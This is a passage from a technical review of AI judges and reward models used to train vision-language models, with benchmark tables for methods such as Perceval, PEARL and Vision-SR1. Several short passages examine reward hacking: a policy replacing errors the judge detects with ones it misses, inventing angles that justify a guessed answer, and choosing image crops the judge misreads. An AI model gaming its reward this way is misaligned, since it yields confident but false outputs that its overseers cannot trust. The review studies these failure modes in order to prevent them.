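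Because the rule requires the detector to find every object, an answer that names more objects is more likely to be wrongly labelled a hallucination. If a detector misses one object in ten, independently, an answer that correctly names five objects has a 41% chance of being mislabelled. A detector can also see objects that aren't there. If it mistakes a folded coat for a cat, it will let an answer about a cat through, and its list may then mislead the stronger model. The list also doesn't record where things are, so "the dog is lying on the bench" passes the object check as long as the detector finds a dog and a bench.

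The published results show that filtering helped one judge but not the other. These are accuracies on the hallucination pairs of *VL-RewardBench*:

| Training data for the judge | Qwen-VL-7B | InternVL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Filtered pairs | 78.2% | 76.6% |
| Filtered pairs with written critiques | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Filtered pairs with written descriptions | 60.4% | 67.4% |

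A strong model wrote the critiques and descriptions as explanations for the judge to imitate. The critiques cover only missing key objects and serious errors, whereas the descriptions gave the strong model more chances to make false statements. Zhang and colleagues think the judges learned its mistakes. If so, asking a judge to describe a picture before giving a verdict is useful only when the description is reliable.

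After further training on its own best critiques, the Qwen judge reached 82.4%. Some of the gain may come from learning how bad answers in this benchmark tend to be worded, though Zhang and colleagues report a contamination check that didn't account for all of it.

The judge was not used to train a policy. In the closest test, it picked the best of 16 responses, which raised three models' scores on a set of everyday image questions by 0.8, 0.5 and 1.5 points. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model lowered the average by 1.8 points, although it did better than the new judge with one of the three models. Most of the improvement was therefore shown only on a fixed test set.

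### Penalties for false words

GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the same advantage. If a policy misreads a sign, reasons badly and still picks the correct option, training reinforces the misreading along with the answer. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, built a judge called Perceval to separate such misreadings from the answer. It compares each claim in an answer with the picture and returns the exact phrases that are false. It was trained on answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the errors, so it may have inherited some of Gemini's misreadings.

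The program then adjusts the advantage $A$ of each word $t$:

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for words in a false phrase and 0 elsewhere, and Min and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In a correct answer with an advantage of 1.5, the words in a false phrase get an advantage of 1.35, so training still makes them more probable, with only a slightly weaker push than the rest of the answer gets. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1.5, they get −1.65.

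They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models with ordinary GRPO and again with these penalties, which they applied only to questions that mainly tested perception.

| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large pictures) | 80.1 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
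| MathVision | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

The trained policies improved on questions with known answers, so the improvement can't be an artifact of Perceval's judgments. But it is small. On the 191 pictures in V*, the smaller model gave six more correct answers and the larger gave four more. Min and colleagues compared several values of $\alpha$ on some of the same tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the smaller model scored 78.5 on V*, below ordinary GRPO. They suggest that a strong penalty does harm because a flagged phrase also contains words that aren't wrong.

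Min and colleagues' test for reward hacking is unconvincing. During training, the share of answers in which Perceval found an error fell and then levelled off. They argue that the share would have kept falling if the policy were learning to exploit Perceval. But the share could also level off while the policy replaced errors that Perceval detects with errors that it misses, and only another judge or a person could detect this.

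Perceval was also useful after training. When it found a false claim, the program cut the answer off just before that claim and let the policy continue from there, up to 16 times. The smaller model reached 89.5% on V* this way, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers. Accuracy from voting had stopped improving by eight answers, as one would expect if the policy kept misreading the same pictures.

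### Perception as a condition for learning

In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first sorted a policy's mistakes on mathematics problems with diagrams into reasoning errors and perception errors. Training with GRPO had greatly reduced the reasoning errors but left the perception errors almost unchanged. Their method, PEARL, therefore tests the policy's perception separately.

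Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple, short-answer questions about each problem's picture. For a problem about a triangle, one question might be what length is marked on its base. During training, the policy answers the checklist five times, and a program compares its answers with GPT-4.1's. If the average score, $\bar R_p$, is 0, the policy skips the main problem. Otherwise, the advantages, which determine how much the policy learns from its attempts at the main problem, are multiplied by $\min(\bar R_p, 0.5)$.

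The gate is very lenient. With four questions on the checklist, the policy gives 20 answers, and one correct answer opens the gate. The problem then has little effect on training, since its advantages are multiplied by 0.05. But the multiplier stops rising once half the answers are correct. A policy that misreads the base of the triangle all five times and answers everything else correctly has an $\bar R_p$ of 0.75, so its reasoning about the triangle receives full weight. The multiplier is also the same for every attempt at a problem, including any that relied on a misreading.

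PEARL blocks learning, but it also rewards correct answers to the checklist, and the reward seems to matter more. The averages below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on six visual reasoning tests, and each row adds to the one above.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| Reward for the checklist | 45.8 |
| Changed sample selection, no KL penalty | 46.7 |
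| Gate and multiplier | 47.9 |

The gate and multiplier account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained over GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues set the checklist reward's weight to zero in a separate run, the average was only 44.8. If the gate was still active in that run, it had little effect on its own.

The benefit carried over to a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which averaged 62.0 before training, 61.1 after GRPO and 63.5 after PEARL. All these figures are for trained policies on tests with known answers. A version with longer checklists, based on detailed descriptions of each picture, averaged 45.5 instead of 47.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a checklist's relevance to the problem matters more than its coverage.

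### Can a model judge itself?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, do without a separate judge. The policy first writes a description of the picture, then its reasoning, then an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and its own description, without the picture, and has to answer again. The description earns

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbf{1}\big[f(c,q)=a^*\big],$$

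where $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $f(c,q)$ the second answer and $a^*$ the known correct answer. GRPO computes separate advantages for the two passes.

This design partly avoids the risk that a model judging itself will miss its own mistakes, because the second pass answers the question using only the description, not the picture, and that answer is checked against the known one. Suppose the question is how many apples are on a table, and the correct answer is four. If the policy describes three apples, the second pass answers three and the description earns no reward.

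Descriptions with other errors can still earn the reward, because it measures whether a description is sufficient for the answer, not whether it is true. If the description includes four apples and a clock that isn't there, the second answer is still four. A policy can also guess the answer to a geometry problem and then describe angles that lead to its guess. If the guess is right, the invented angles earn the full reward.

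Li and colleagues trained each model twice on the same 47,000 examples, once rewarding only the final answer and once also rewarding the description. Over seven tests, the description reward modestly raised the average for all three models, from 47.1 to 48.8 for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 50.7 to 52.2 for a 7-billion-parameter one and from 46.0 to 49.5 for MiMo-VL-7B, which comes from a different developer. When Zhang and colleagues compared Vision-SR1 with PEARL on their own six tests, Vision-SR1 beat GRPO at the smaller size (37.2 against 34.8) and lost to it at the larger (42.1 against 44.2).

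It is less clear that the policy's descriptions improved. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how often a policy answered correctly despite an insufficient description. They report that the description reward lowered this rate from 10.4% to 9.4% in the smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% in the larger. However, the simple average of the larger model's seven published rates is 8.7% with or without the reward. On RealWorldQA, a set of everyday photographs, the larger model's rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4% with the reward.

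*RLAIF-V* is a harder test of self-judging because the judge had to look at the picture and had no known answer to compare against. OmniLMM-12B checked the claims in its own answers and was trained on the results. People found hallucinations in 52.7% of its answers before training and 35.6% after, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

A model can correct some of its own false statements, probably because it writes things in a long description that it would deny if asked about them directly. It cannot correct an error if it misidentifies the object in both situations, and such errors may make up much of the remaining 35.6%. A judge with better visual recognition still helps. In the comparison of labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing OmniLMM-12B with the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 33.0% to 20.6%.

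### Looking again

In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the policy crops the image to look closer at details, and a judge with fixed weights, Qwen3-VL-Max, scores each crop as evidence. A separate text check scores the final answer. Cropping should help with small objects like the missed tennis ball, since the judge no longer has to find them in a large picture.

The policy chooses the crops, so training could favour crops that the judge misreads. The judge also receives the correct answer with each crop. If the answer is "EXIT" and the crop shows an unreadable sign, the judge may accept the crop as evidence because it has been given the answer, which would be a form of response anchoring. The text check on the final answer limits the damage, since a wrong answer still fails that check even if the judge misreads the crop.

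*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes a judge in which a model plans which checks to run for each question. The model's instructions recommend a visual check in almost all cases, with one version for photographs and another for charts and diagrams. They suggest adding an exact match for counts and yes-or-no questions, and a numerical tolerance for estimates. The exact match only compares two pieces of text, so it can't misread a picture, but it also can't detect when an answer that gives the right number of apples mentions a clock that isn't in the picture.

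### What a check costs

Checking claims takes far more computing than training on the results. Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours collecting feedback for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6 hours training it, on a machine with eight GPUs. If those hours cover all four rounds of 4,000 instructions, each instruction took about 86 seconds of GPU time, including writing the candidate answers.

Self-checks take less computing time. Vision-SR1's second pass lengthened 20 training steps from 10.5 to 13 hours, an increase of 24%, although the paper also gives the overhead as 10 to 15%. PEARL took less time to train than DAPO, a related method without a checklist, partly because it skips the long reasoning on problems whose pictures the policy can't read at all. In *VL-GENRM*, the detector adds no computing time to a verdict because it runs only while the researchers prepare the training data.

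Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for their 10,000 human comparisons, or 30 cents each. GPT-4V cost 0.4 cents per instruction in *VLFeedback*, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 10 cents per run in *OSReward*. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a strong model reading several screenshots can evidently cost a third as much as a person comparing two short answers.

### Abstaining and asking a person

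A judge can also decline to give a score, which in GRPO is much safer than a wrong guess. If the judge in the constructed apple example had abstained on the picture it misread, and the algorithm had left that picture out, the other three would have had equal scores and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. If a person had counted the apples instead, all four updates would have been in the right direction.

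Deciding which verdicts to refer to a person is difficult. The judge in *RLAIF-V* produces a probability for every claim, but the scoring rule treats a 51% "no" the same as a 99% "no". A developer could refer the claims near 50%, which would catch uncertain verdicts but miss confident misreadings, such as GPT-4V's answer that there was no clock when one was on the wall. Judges also do not reliably abstain when they lack evidence. GPT-5 mini rarely did so when given black pictures.

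Another option is to have a person check every output the judge accepts. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate, the judge accepts 140, of which 95 are failures. Checking all 140 at 30 cents each would cost $42 and remove the false positives. Once half the attempts succeed, the judge accepts 500, and checking them costs $150 but removes only 50 failures. Human checks are therefore the best value early in training on hard tasks, when false positives make up most of the rewards.

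The calculation assumes that people are always right and that 30 cents is enough. That may be too little for a robot video, which takes longer to watch than two short answers take to read. People would also be unable to reach a verdict on some referrals, since about a third of the public robot videos in Chen's study were too unclear to judge.
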